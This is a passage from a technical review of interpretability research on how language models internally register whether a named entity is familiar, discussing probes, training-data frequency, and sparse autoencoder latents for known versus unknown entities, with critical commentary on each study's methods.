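Probes trained on one domain mostly worked on the others. Between athletes, writers and musicians, they scored 0.985 to 0.998. The worst results all involved cities. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes. But the prompts for people began "Who is", while those for cities began "What is", so Brzezinka repeated the measurements for writers and cities with the same opening, "What do you know about". Probes trained on writers then separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly in all four models. Probes trained on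 cities still did worse on writers, scoring between 0.82 and 0.98. The wording of the question therefore explains the failures of probes trained on writers, but only some of the failures of probes trained on cities. The results also show that a probe at the end of the prompt can learn features of the question along with those of the name.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

A model can tell famous people from invented ones almost perfectly and still be unable to say much that is true about the famous ones. Brzezinka sampled five answers for each athlete and had another language model mark them. The strict test required all five answers to be correct, and the models passed it for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes, in order of size. Across the same models, the better dispersion measure stayed between 0.95 and 0.98. The small models often identified an athlete correctly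 and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

The strict test understates the models' knowledge because it did not allow for answers cut off at the 64-token limit. A softer test required the right person and sport and no invented major achievement, but allowed cut-off answers and harmless omissions. Under that test, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Accuracy rises steeply with model size under both tests, but the familiarity result had little room to rise because famous and invented names are easy to separate. The comparison therefore would not reveal whether larger models are better at recognising moderately famous people.

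The signal was weaker in two Gemma 4 models, which do not specialise in Polish. Averaged over the four domains, dispersion separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger. It worked worst for athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. This suggests the measure depends on how familiar a name is to the model being tested rather than on how famous the researcher considers it.

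Among the famous athletes alone, the hidden states did not reliably predict which answers were right. In the comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the better dispersion measure scored 0.68 to 0.78 and probes scored 0.58 to 0.93. With only 42 names and dozens of layers to choose from, scores around 0.7 can easily arise by chance. The highest score, 0.93 for a probe on the largest model, may reflect a real but weak signal.

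This result can be reconciled with KEEN, which did predict accuracy from hidden states, because Gottesman and Geva tested subjects that ranged from very famous to almost unknown. Across that range, familiarity and accuracy rise together. A group of uniformly famous athletes has little of that variation for a probe to use. Cheang and colleagues found much the same for false answers about people the model had learned a good deal about.

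Brzezinka also tested semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. It separated famous from invented athletes less well than dispersion did, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, but predicted false answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87. Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy is better at detecting errors. But the two tests are not equivalent, because the one for semantic entropy covered all 126 athletes. The models could hardly be right about the 84 obscure and invented ones, so familiarity may again explain much of this result.

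The Bielik models refused only twice in 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented people. Given the same prompts, the larger Gemma model refused in all five samples for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A readable familiarity signal can therefore exist in models that refuse at very different rates.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect unsupported names, dates and citations in a model's own long answers as it writes them. To produce the labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. On text with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling pipeline caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged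 16% of the unchanged entities. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe near the top of the network detected unsupported entities with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Training small additional weights in the model along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. An entity can exist and still be labelled unsupported, such as a real city wrongly given as somebody's birthplace, and the probes sometimes reacted to whole false claims. They therefore detect something broader than unfamiliar names.

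### Spelling, length and plausibility

A probe that separates two lists of names may be responding to the names as strings. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares six ways of telling real entities from fake ones. One is the norm of the entity token's vector in the embedding matrix, which is lower for unknown entities. No layer has yet looked anything up or combined the parts of the name, so this difference can come only from the token itself. Later layers receive the vector as input, and a probe on those layers could use what remains of the difference.

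Small differences in the text can also cause large changes in hidden states. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, subtracted the hidden states of closely matched prompts in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. At layer 20, the difference between the last-token states of "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" had a norm of about 68. Changing only the first word from "The" to "the" produced a difference with a norm of about 40, although the meaning stayed the same. The first position in a prompt is unusually sensitive, so a change inside a name would probably have a smaller effect. Tuomi recommends comparing prompts with the same number of tokens, since otherwise the difference includes information about position.

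Token count is the easiest of these rival explanations to rule out. Among Brzezinka's writers and musicians, it separated famous from invented names no better than chance, yet the dispersion measures still reached 0.95 to 0.98. Cities were harder to match by token count because several major Polish city names are a single token in one of the two tokenizers, and no invented place name can be that short.

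String frequency is harder to control for. Brzezinka treats the comparison of obscure and invented names, at 0.70 to 0.82, as an upper limit on what spelling and plausibility contribute to the main result. That limit depends on famous and obscure names being equally common as strings, but the parts of a famous name appear in text more often because the person is famous. Famous and invented names could therefore differ more in spelling than obscure and invented names do. The comparison of famous and obscure athletes has the same weakness, and token counts don't correct for it.

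Invented names should also be plausible, since a model might otherwise detect only that a name looks odd. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, had a language model replace each real subject with an invented one of a similar background. For the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, for example, they asked it for other Australian-sounding names. They then took a sample of 1,000 names for each type of fact and searched for them in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. Depending on the type of fact, the median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names and between 0 and 2 for invented ones.

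Srinivas and colleagues trained probes at the entity token of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probes separated real from invented subjects with an AUROC above 0.90 and worked best at layers just before the middle of the network. The invented names came from similar backgrounds to the real ones, so exotic-sounding names are unlikely to explain the result. The probes were trained on whether a name was real, rather than on whether Pythia could state facts about the subject. The counts also confirm that the two groups differ greatly in how often the exact names appear, which may matter even if a model has learned nothing else about the person.

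The more plausible an invented name is, the more likely it is to belong to a real person. Srinivas and colleagues' probes did worst on questions about places of birth and death, and the invented names for these questions also appeared most often in the Pile. They suggest that this made the labels noisier. Other studies screen names with a web search, which can find invented names that belong to real people but can't establish whether a name was in a model's training data.

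A new name can contain familiar parts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) includes an invented bird species, "Lophura brennae". *Lophura* is a real genus of pheasants, so a model could easily add information about pheasants to the name. Near-misses such as "Michael Joordan", which Ferrando and colleagues found can activate a latent for unknown entities, share even more with a famous name. No single set of control names avoids all these problems. Obscure real names have natural spelling, but the model may know something about them. It is less likely to know anything about invented names, but they are harder to match as strings.

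### Famous but not real

Famous fictional names help separate familiarity from existence. The hidden state for Hogwarts should resemble the one for Eton College if it mainly reflects familiarity, or the one for a newly invented school if it mainly reflects existence. Geva and colleagues found that GPT-2 has a rich set of associations with Iron Man, which suggests that enrichment doesn't depend on whether the entity exists.

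Few studies directly test whether models distinguish these kinds of names. A good test would measure hidden states at the names of famous real, famous fictional, obscure real and invented entities, matched for type and length. Brzezinka's study has no fictional entities, and the studies that include them have no separate group of obscure real entities. Most of the evidence in those studies also comes from what models say about a name, or from complete statements, rather than from the representation of the name itself.

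Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues come closest in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). To study whether fine-tuning on false documents weakens a model's grasp of what is real, they first tested unmodified models on 50 real, 49 fictional and 47 invented entities. One of their prompts is "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", and they compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Sutradhar and Roger adapted this test for Qwen3-8B. They paired each of 24 famous fictional and 24 invented entities with a real one of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The table shows the average probability of "real" as a share of the combined probability of "real" and "fictional". The figures for the first two models come from a subset of 40 entities of each kind.

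| Model | Real | Famous fictional | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 91% | 7% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92% | 8% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% and 95% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, the first figure under "Real" is for the partners of the famous fictional entities and the second for the partners of the invented ones.

All three models rate famous fictional entities as very unlikely to be real, so familiarity alone doesn't determine their answers. They may reject fictional and invented entities for different reasons. A model can reject Hogwarts because it has learned that the school comes from a series of novels. It has learned nothing about Orrenhaus Labs, one of the invented companies, so it can only treat the name's unfamiliarity as a sign that the company doesn't exist. This difference would explain why Llama is less certain about invented entities than about fictional ones, though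 the output probabilities can't confirm it.

The choice of questions and entities also makes the separation look cleaner than it is. Nutter and colleagues tried fifteen wordings and kept the seven that separated real from unreal entities by more than 50 percentage points. One rejected wording, "In truth, Hogwarts is", followed by "real" or "not real", produced no separation. They also dropped five entities, four of them invented, that Llama put on the wrong side of 50% or close to it. "I don't know" was not an available answer. The study had no group of obscure real places, so the results don't show whether the models would also call an unfamiliar village fictional.

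Nutter and colleagues also trained linear probes on hidden states from true and false statements about unrelated matters, such as cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, then applied them to statements that an entity exists. In Qwen3-14B, the probes gave an average probability of 76% for real entities and 45% for invented ones. This gap of about 30 points is much smaller than the one in the model's answers, which was more than 80 points. The probes used hidden states from the end of each statement and were trained to classify it as true or false, so they can't show whether the hidden states at the name alone indicate that the entity exists.

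Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared familiar fiction with unfamiliar invented content in 21 models. One fictional statement is "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which names the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. An invented counterpart places the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. To limit differences in spelling, they built the invented words so that pairs of letters occur about as often as in the real or fictional statements.

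Researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then retrained it with either the fictional or the invented statements relabelled as true, and counted how many of the actually true statements it no longer classified as true. A much larger effect from invented statements than from fictional ones would suggest that the model represents the two kinds differently. The effects were small, below 2% for cities, 4% for medical statements and 8% for definitions, and which kind had the larger effect varied.

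The difference was much larger when Dies and colleagues placed 100 fictional or invented statements before a question about a true one. After invented statements about cities, the median model stopped accepting 51% to 53% of the true statements it had previously accepted. After fictional statements, the figure was 27%, or 17% if the statements were true within their stories. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar content makes a model's judgements less stable. But answering "neither true nor false" also counted as no longer accepting a statement, and a hundred sentences about places like Norminsk may make that answer seem more appropriate.

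The probabilities that the models gave to the last words of these statements also indicate how familiar the content was. On average, they were highest for true statements about real things, followed by false statements about real things, fictional statements, and invented ones. Some of the fiction is not well known, though. For example, one medical statement recommends the Trump Virus as a treatment for Xenovirus Takis-B.

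## How familiarity depends on frequency in the training data

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, even the smallest model scored close to the maximum at telling famous names from invented ones. This result fits a signal that switches on for any name in the training data, but it also fits one that rises a little with each mention, because either would separate the two groups almost perfectly. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers need names ranging from famous to obscure and an estimate of how often each appeared in the training data.

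Researchers first studied how frequency affects a model's answers. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the link is probably causal. In 2023, Mallen, Asai and colleagues published the PopQA questions and showed that accuracy also rises with the subject's Wikipedia page views. Page views have since become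 the usual stand-in for training counts, because few developers publish their training data.

### When a relation becomes linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) took the question from answers to hidden states. Let s be the hidden state at a subject such as Miles Davis, and o the state from which the model predicts "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two, so o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt. For some relations, however, one simple formula gives nearly the same result:

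o ≈ W s + b

The same matrix W and vector b have to work for every musician and every instrument. Together they are called a linear relational embedding. To estimate them, the researchers took eight examples of a relation and calculated how each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix, ∂F/∂s, and averaging over the examples gives

W = mean of ∂F/∂s

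b = mean of F(s, c) − (∂F/∂s) s

Inverting the formula gives the change to s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar" if the formula is right. The test is to add that change at the subject and check whether the model now predicts "guitar". The causality score is the share of such edits that succeed.

Merullo and colleagues studied 25 factual relations, such as countries' capitals and people's mothers, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They used two OLMo models, whose developers publish both the training data and the order in which the model reads it. This let them rebuild the training batches and count how often each subject had appeared in the same sequence as its object by a given point in training. They had no batches for GPT-J, so they counted over its whole training collection, the Pile.

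The average number of times a relation's pairs appeared together in the training data had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality score. The mean score passed 0.9 once that average reached about 1,097 for GPT-J and 1,998 for OLMo-7B. The smaller OLMo-1B needed more than twice as many as OLMo-7B, about 4,447.

The researchers tested eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion, and found that the stage of training mattered little once a relation's pairs had appeared often enough. If the pairs were already common enough at 41 billion tokens, the model very likely had a good linear representation of the relation by then, although almost all of its training was still to come. Later training helps mainly because the model sees the pairs more times.

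Merullo and colleagues also used the relationship in reverse, taking the presence or absence of linear structure to help estimate roughly how often individual terms appear in training data. They predicted 57,867 occurrences of "Brown University", the answer to where Emma Watson studied, and the true number was 80,660. They predicted 575 occurrences of "Jensen Huang", the answer to who runs Nvidia, and the true number was 1,603.

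Each linear relational embedding belongs to a relation, and the counts are averages over all of that relation's pairs. A relation above the threshold may therefore include some very obscure subjects, so these thresholds do not mean that a model comes to know an entity after 2,000 mentions. The researchers also compared existing relations without changing the counts, so relations with frequent pairs may be easier to represent for other reasons.

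### Ten levels of popularity

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, a second study from July 2026, Brzezinka measured familiarity name by name. A pilot used the 336 real entities from the first study and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.75 between a familiarity score and page views. This looks like a graded signal, but a yes-or-no signal could produce the same number. Half of these entities were famous and half obscure. Suppose that the score and the page views both put every famous name above every obscure one, but that the score orders the names within each half at random. Ranks within a half have a quarter of the variance of ranks over the whole list, so the correlation is

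1 − ¼ = 0.75

The correlation also held among the famous names alone, which is better evidence for a graded signal. For the main experiment, Brzezinka ranked real entities with a Polish Wikipedia article by page views over twelve months and drew 30 from each tenth of the ranking for each of the same four domains. With 60 invented names per domain, the full set has 1,200 real and 240 invented entities.

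For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe at the end of the prompt to distinguish the most popular 30% of real names from invented ones. Each real name was then scored by a version of the probe that had not been trained on it. The table shows how closely the scores followed page views among real entities, averaged over the four domains.

| Family | Main training | Sizes tested (billion parameters) | Spearman correlation with page views |
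|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Polish from the start | 1.5 to 11 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | Other developers' models, trained further on Polish | 4 to 12 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 | Multilingual | 4 and 12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | Multilingual | 1.7 to 14 | 0.00 to 0.11 |

Familiarity is therefore at least partly a matter of degree in the Polish model families. The correlation rose with model size within Bielik, but size alone is not enough, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached only 0.11. With only four families, training differences other than the amount of Polish could also explain the pattern.

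Brzezinka also tested the models that the PLLuM models were built from, which allows a closer comparison. The correlation was 0.10 for Mistral NeMo 12B and 0.28 for the PLLuM model based on it. It was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for the PLLuM model based on that. The architecture, tokenizer and size are the same within each pair, so the added training must have made the signal more graded. The comparison supports an effect of exposure to Polish text, but the added training also included practice in following instructions, and Brzezinka did not count how often the names occurred in it.

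### Real names that all look equally real

The results for Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are harder to interpret. On a held-out set of names, probes separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.87 in the larger Gemma model and 0.86 in the largest Qwen model. Yet the scores hardly differed between the most and least popular real names. This may be because the models carry a nearly yes-or-no signal for whether a name occurred in training at all. Every real entity in the dataset has a Wikipedia article, so even the most obscure may have occurred a few times.

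Another explanation is that the probe responds to how the names are spelled. Brzezinka trained classifiers on only short sequences of letters, and the best of them separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786. The probes on the largest model of each family reached 0.859 to 0.934. Brzezinka attributes the difference to something other than spelling. But a language model has been trained on far more Polish names than this dataset contains, so its hidden states may reflect much subtler features of spelling than a letter-sequence classifier can learn. Therefore, 0.786 is a lower bound on how well spelling alone can separate real from invented names.

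Some of this information is available before the first layer. *LLMs universally learn a feature representing token frequency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a direction in the embedding matrix that tracks how common each token is. In 20 models with 10 million to 70 billion parameters, its correlation with the logarithm of token frequency was typically about 0.9. An unknown entity can still have a name made of common tokens, such as the player Wilson Brown. But if invented names contain rarer tokens than real ones do, a probe can use token frequency to help tell them apart.

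Spelling is a less convincing explanation for Bielik, because all the names are real and the score still rises with their popularity. The share of Bielik's answers that another language model marked as correct also rose, from 6% for the least popular tenth of names to 68% for the most popular tenth. Qwen3 14B reached only 16% even for the most popular names.

Familiarity scores and correct answers could both just follow popularity. Brzezinka reports that in Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B, the scores still helped to predict errors after accounting for page views and domain. The Qwen result depends on only 7 entities, out of 240 real ones, for which most answers were correct. Brzezinka also writes that, for Bielik, the probe's score works better than page views for deciding which questions to answer. But the reported average error rates, 0.662 for the probe's score and 0.606 for page views, suggest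 the opposite.

The language of the question made little difference. Brzezinka kept the names from the first study and changed only the question, from the Polish "Kim jest" to "Who is". In four Bielik and two Gemma models, probes trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC in the other, but they had seen the same names during training. On new names, the Bielik probes kept 98% to 100% and the Gemma probes only 74% to 93%. Asking in English did not improve Gemma's results, so it more likely has little information about the Polish entities than difficulty with Polish questions.

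### What page views miss

All these correlations depend on how well page views reflect an entity's frequency in the training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with actual mention counts. They searched the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3 for people, places, organisations, works of art and products, including aliases that a language model judged unambiguous. From 5,000 random entities of each type, they kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest.

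Page views had an average Spearman correlation of 0.755 with the counts, which the researchers regard as strong agreement. But they had selected two extreme groups, and by the same arithmetic as in Brzezinka's pilot, a measure that only separates the groups would score about 0.75. Within the groups, the average correlation was only 0.41 among the frequent entities and 0.10 among the rare ones, and it was practically zero for rare people and places.

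Page views can therefore distinguish a celebrity from an unknown, but they barely rank unknowns against one another. This matters more for a ten-step scale than for broad popularity groups like those of Cheang and colleagues. A correlation of 0.57 in Bielik may also understate how closely the signal follows exposure, because errors in the page views weaken any correlation with them.

The mismatch arises partly because Brzezinka counted page views over a recent twelve-month window, while the models had finished training earlier. Mozafari and colleagues stopped their counts at the end of 2024, when the training data ends, because interest in an entity can rise later, as it did with Greenland. Language also contributes to the mismatch. Views of Polish Wikipedia measure what people look up in Polish, and a musician who is famous in Poland may hardly appear in the text that Gemma or Qwen learned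 from. The flat curves for these models may therefore come from using the wrong measure of exposure, and they do not establish that familiarity is a yes-or-no matter.

Mozafari and colleagues also asked two OLMo 3 models which of two entities was more popular, and ranked the entities from the answers. The 32-billion-parameter model's ranking correlated with the training counts at 0.80 overall, 0.51 among frequent entities and 0.31 among rare ones. Its judgements thus reflect exposure to some extent even where page views barely do. The researchers conclude that the judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow page views. However, they compared both measures with exposure and did not report how well the judgements agree with page views. A model may also judge popularity from facts it has learned, such as that a singer won major awards, without any internal measure of how often it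 has seen the name.

### Mentions of a name and mentions of a fact

Even an exact count of the documents about an entity may not predict whether a model can answer a question about it. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents about the question entity alone no longer correlated with accuracy when the question and answer entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. For example, a person's name may appear thousands of times in the training data but rarely near the name of that person's mother. The model should then register the person's name as familiar but be unable to answer a question about who the mother is.

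In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They first labelled the entities that each passage refers to, which lets researchers count both kinds of mention. The labels cover phrases such as "the team" as well as names, and they distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team. A string search cannot do this. When the researchers searched for all of an entity's aliases and ignored capital letters, the share of results that mentioned the entity fell to 27% as they included more passages. With their labels, it stayed above 97%. Counts that include aliases, like those of Mozafari and colleagues, therefore depend heavily on how well ambiguous aliases have been removed.

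They then gave the largest model questions from PopQA and compared five possible predictors of its accuracy: the number of passages that mention the subject, the answer, or both, and the page views of the subject and of the answer. The number of passages that mention both was the best predictor. It was also the best predictor for models trained on much broader collections of text.

A familiarity signal should follow the subject's own count more closely than the joint count if it reflects how often the name appeared in training, but joint counts should matter more if it reflects how many facts the model can retrieve. None of these studies tests a probe against both counts. The Bielik models tend to identify an athlete correctly and then invent championships, which fits the idea that recognizing an entity requires fewer or less specific mentions than recalling particular facts about it.

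How often a subject and answer appear together does not fully determine what a model learns. Gottesman and colleagues tested the largest model every 20,000 training steps and counted how often each fact's subject and answer had appeared together since the last test. The model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times. Some of these changes may be guesses that were right at one test and wrong at the next, especially for questions about a person's religion or country, which have few plausible answers.

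How a passage refers to the entities also seems to matter. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both entities explicitly instead of using a phrase such as "the 47th president". This would make sense if enrichment depends on the tokens of the name, because a passage without the name doesn't train the model to retrieve the fact from that name. The finding is only a correlation, and the rarest facts showed no difference because nearly all their mentions were explicit.

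### Frequency as an early shortcut

To find out what uneven frequencies cause, researchers have to change them and retrain a model. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using small models and questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but France appears 211.5 million times in the training text of OLMo 2 and Brazil 67.3 million times. A model that picks the more frequent name will incorrectly answer France.

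The models had 163 million parameters and learned from ordinary text with up to 1% of worked comparisons mixed in. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict which of two entities the model would choose:

P(first entity) = σ( β₀ + β₁ log(n₁/n₂) + β₂ log(v₁/v₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times each entity has appeared in training so far, and v₁ and v₂ are the true values, such as areas. β₀ captures a preference for the entity that comes first or last in the question. The researchers then left out one term at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became.

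The influence of frequency peaked after 200 training steps and faded by step 1,000, however many worked comparisons the training text contained. The models then tended to choose by position. Only those trained on text with at least 0.1% worked comparisons went on to choose by the true values, and those with 1% did so without first preferring a position. Even late in training, the models did better when the correct country was also the more frequent one.

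When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the models' early reliance on frequency became much weaker. When the worked comparisons were balanced too, this reliance nearly vanished, and the models learned to compare areas earliest. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the reliance, although balancing the countries also changes the text's topics. For example, there may be fewer passages on American politics and more on tropical fruit in Madagascar.

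The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained without added comparisons, showed a similar pattern. At its first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of its choices for 15 of 18 question types. These included eight of the nine types that ask for the smaller value. The more frequent name is usually wrong for those questions, so early knowledge of the right answers can't explain the preference for frequent names.

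A model could, however, prefer frequent names without a familiarity signal at the entity token. Even a model that has learned little beyond which words are common could favour France just by giving common tokens higher scores at the output. Chan and colleagues leave open whether any internal representation tracks how often an entity appeared in the training data.

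## Sparse autoencoder latents for known and unknown entities

A probe learns from labelled names and may pick up an accidental difference between the lists, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels. If one of the autoencoder's latents separates known from unknown entities, the model probably represents something like familiarity whenever it processes a name. Ferrando and colleagues searched for such latents in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in a study they posted in November 2024 and presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025.

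They used existing autoencoders. For the Gemma models, these came from Gemma Scope, a public Google DeepMind collection with dictionaries for every layer (a dictionary is the full set of latents that one autoencoder has learned). For Llama, they came from a similar collection called Llama Scope. Both collections were trained on base models, so any latents found in them had formed before chat training taught the model to decline questions.

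### Sorting entities by what the model can state

The dataset contains 34,734 entities from Wikidata: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. Ferrando and colleagues also collected attributes for each type. Players have a birthplace, birth date and teams; films have a director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast; cities have a country, population, elevation and coordinates; and songs have an artist, album, year and genre.

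The researchers turned each attribute into an unfinished sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and compared the model's continuation with Wikidata using approximate string matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling. They classified an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none, and they dropped entities with exactly one right answer. They used half of the remaining entities for the search, a tenth for choosing settings and the rest for testing.

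This rule gives a guessing model more chances with some entity types than with others. Suppose a model has no information about an entity but guesses each attribute correctly 20% of the time. It would get at least two right for about 34% of films, which have six attributes, but only for about 10% of players, which have three. Guessing is less likely to succeed for cities, because only the country is easy to guess and a second right answer has to be a number or a pair of coordinates.

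Ferrando and colleagues reply that they needed a reasonable division, not a perfect one. Random labeling mistakes would make a good latent look worse. But guesses are not entirely random. A model can guess the genre of a film with "Zombie" in its title, so the known group may contain more names that reveal something about the entity.

### Scoring the latents

The researchers ran the model on the prompts and recorded which latents were active, meaning above zero, at the entity token. For each latent they calculated the share of known entities and the share of unknown entities on which it was active. The separation score is the difference:

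s = f(known) − f(unknown)

A latent scores 1 if it is active on every known entity and no unknown ones. The score for finding unknown-entity latents reverses the subtraction, taking the fraction of unknown entities on which a latent is active minus the fraction of known ones.

They wanted latents that work for any type of entity, so they calculated each latent's score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked the latents by their lowest score. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, because those respond to many things other than entity names. The table illustrates the selection with invented counts for three latents, assuming 200 known and 200 unknown entities of each type. Each cell lists the number of known entities that activate the latent, the number of unknown entities that do, and the score.

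| Latent (invented data) | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score | Active on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190, 10: 0.90 | 180, 20: 0.80 | 60, 40: 0.10 | 170, 30: 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| B | 150, 30: 0.60 | 140, 40: 0.50 | 130, 50: 0.40 | 136, 36: 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6% |
| C | 180, 20: 0.80 | 170, 30: 0.70 | 160, 40: 0.60 | 170, 30: 0.70 | 0.60 | 5.0% |

The procedure selects latent B. Latent A does better than B on three of the four types but barely separates known from unknown cities. Latent C has the highest minimum across the four types, but the filter removes it because it is active on one random token in twenty.

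In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The highest minimum score across the four entity types followed a similar course. Early layers therefore mostly have weaker latents that work for particular types, and latents that work for all four appear in the middle of the network. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. In Pythia, the early MLP layers had looked up an athlete's sport by layer 6, so the general latents seem to appear somewhat after the lookup. This order would make sense if the model registers familiarity from how much the lookup produces, although the comparison is between different models.

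The chosen latents for Gemma 2 2B are number 7957 at layer 13 for known entities and number 11898 at layer 15 for unknown ones. Che and Li (2026) point out in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that the layer numbers can be confusing, because Ferrando and colleagues read the residual stream as it enters layer 15, while Gemma Scope labels the same point as the output of layer 14.

A search like this one will make the winners look somewhat too good. With about 16,000 latents in each layer's dictionary, there were more than 400,000 candidates. Che and Li, whose main aim was to audit whether the model uses these latents, first checked the separation on 800 entities from the original test set. The known-entity latent reached an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745. The separation therefore holds up on names outside the search, but it is far from complete. For a signal that is simply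 on or off,

AUROC = (1 + s) / 2

so these results would correspond to separation scores of about 0.75 and 0.49. Ferrando and colleagues describe the best latents as firing almost exclusively on one group. That is too strong for the unknown-entity latent, at least in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that Che and Li tested. The original labels came from the base model, and chat training may have changed what the model can recall about some entities.

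### What the latents respond to

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the two latents with pairs of similar names. The known-entity latent is active on Michael Jordan, LeBron James, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan", Wilson Brown, a city called Anthon, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The film and song pairs are the most revealing. *12 Angry Men* and "20 Angry Men" end in the same word, so the last token alone cannot explain why the latents respond differently. The model must have combined the words and registered that one combination is a film it has learned about. But these are selected examples, and a changed title may be a special case, because the model could be registering a change to a phrase it has memorised.

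Ferrando and colleagues also had a language model write sentences about other types of entity, to see whether the latents extend beyond the four types in the dataset. Some sentences mention companies, landmarks and scientists, such as L'Oréal, the Acropolis and Isaac Newton. Others contain fantasy names, such as the "Myroskian Sea" and the "Vexnor device". The researchers take the activations on these sentences as a sign that the latents are very general. However, the fantasy sentences are a rather easy test of unfamiliarity because most of the names look invented, and a few names, such as the Jabberwock and the Philosopher's Stone, are famous.

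A better test used 283 songs released after August 2024, which Ferrando and colleagues give as the models' knowledge cutoff. These are the titles of real songs, so they avoid the odd wording of "Turquoise Submarine". The table shows how often each model's latents were active on them.

| Latent for | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known entities | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |

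The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. In Gemma 2 2B, the two latents' rates add up to 59%, so at least 41% of the new titles activated neither latent. The two latents are therefore not opposite ends of one scale, and an inactive unknown-entity latent is poor evidence that the model knows a song. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training data as the names of older songs or as ordinary phrases, which could explain some of the activity of the known-entity latents.

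The unknown-entity latent's response also varies in strength. Che and Li measured the latent's value before its threshold was applied, on 400 questions about unknown entities. The median was 4.8, half of the values lay between 1.5 and 8.5, and the highest was 31.7. These figures give the latent's natural range on unfamiliar names, against which to judge any experiment that sets its value artificially.

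Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, describes the unknown-entity latent as "proper nouns and names associated with various individuals and entities". This description was generated by a small OpenAI model and does not mention unfamiliarity. It doesn't contradict Ferrando and colleagues, because most names in web text belong to people whom a small model knows little about, and the text snippets given to the labeller don't show which names Gemma recognises. The latent's link to unfamiliarity appears only when unknown entities are compared with known ones, and the name "unknown-entity latent" comes from that comparison.

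### Predictable words and odd names

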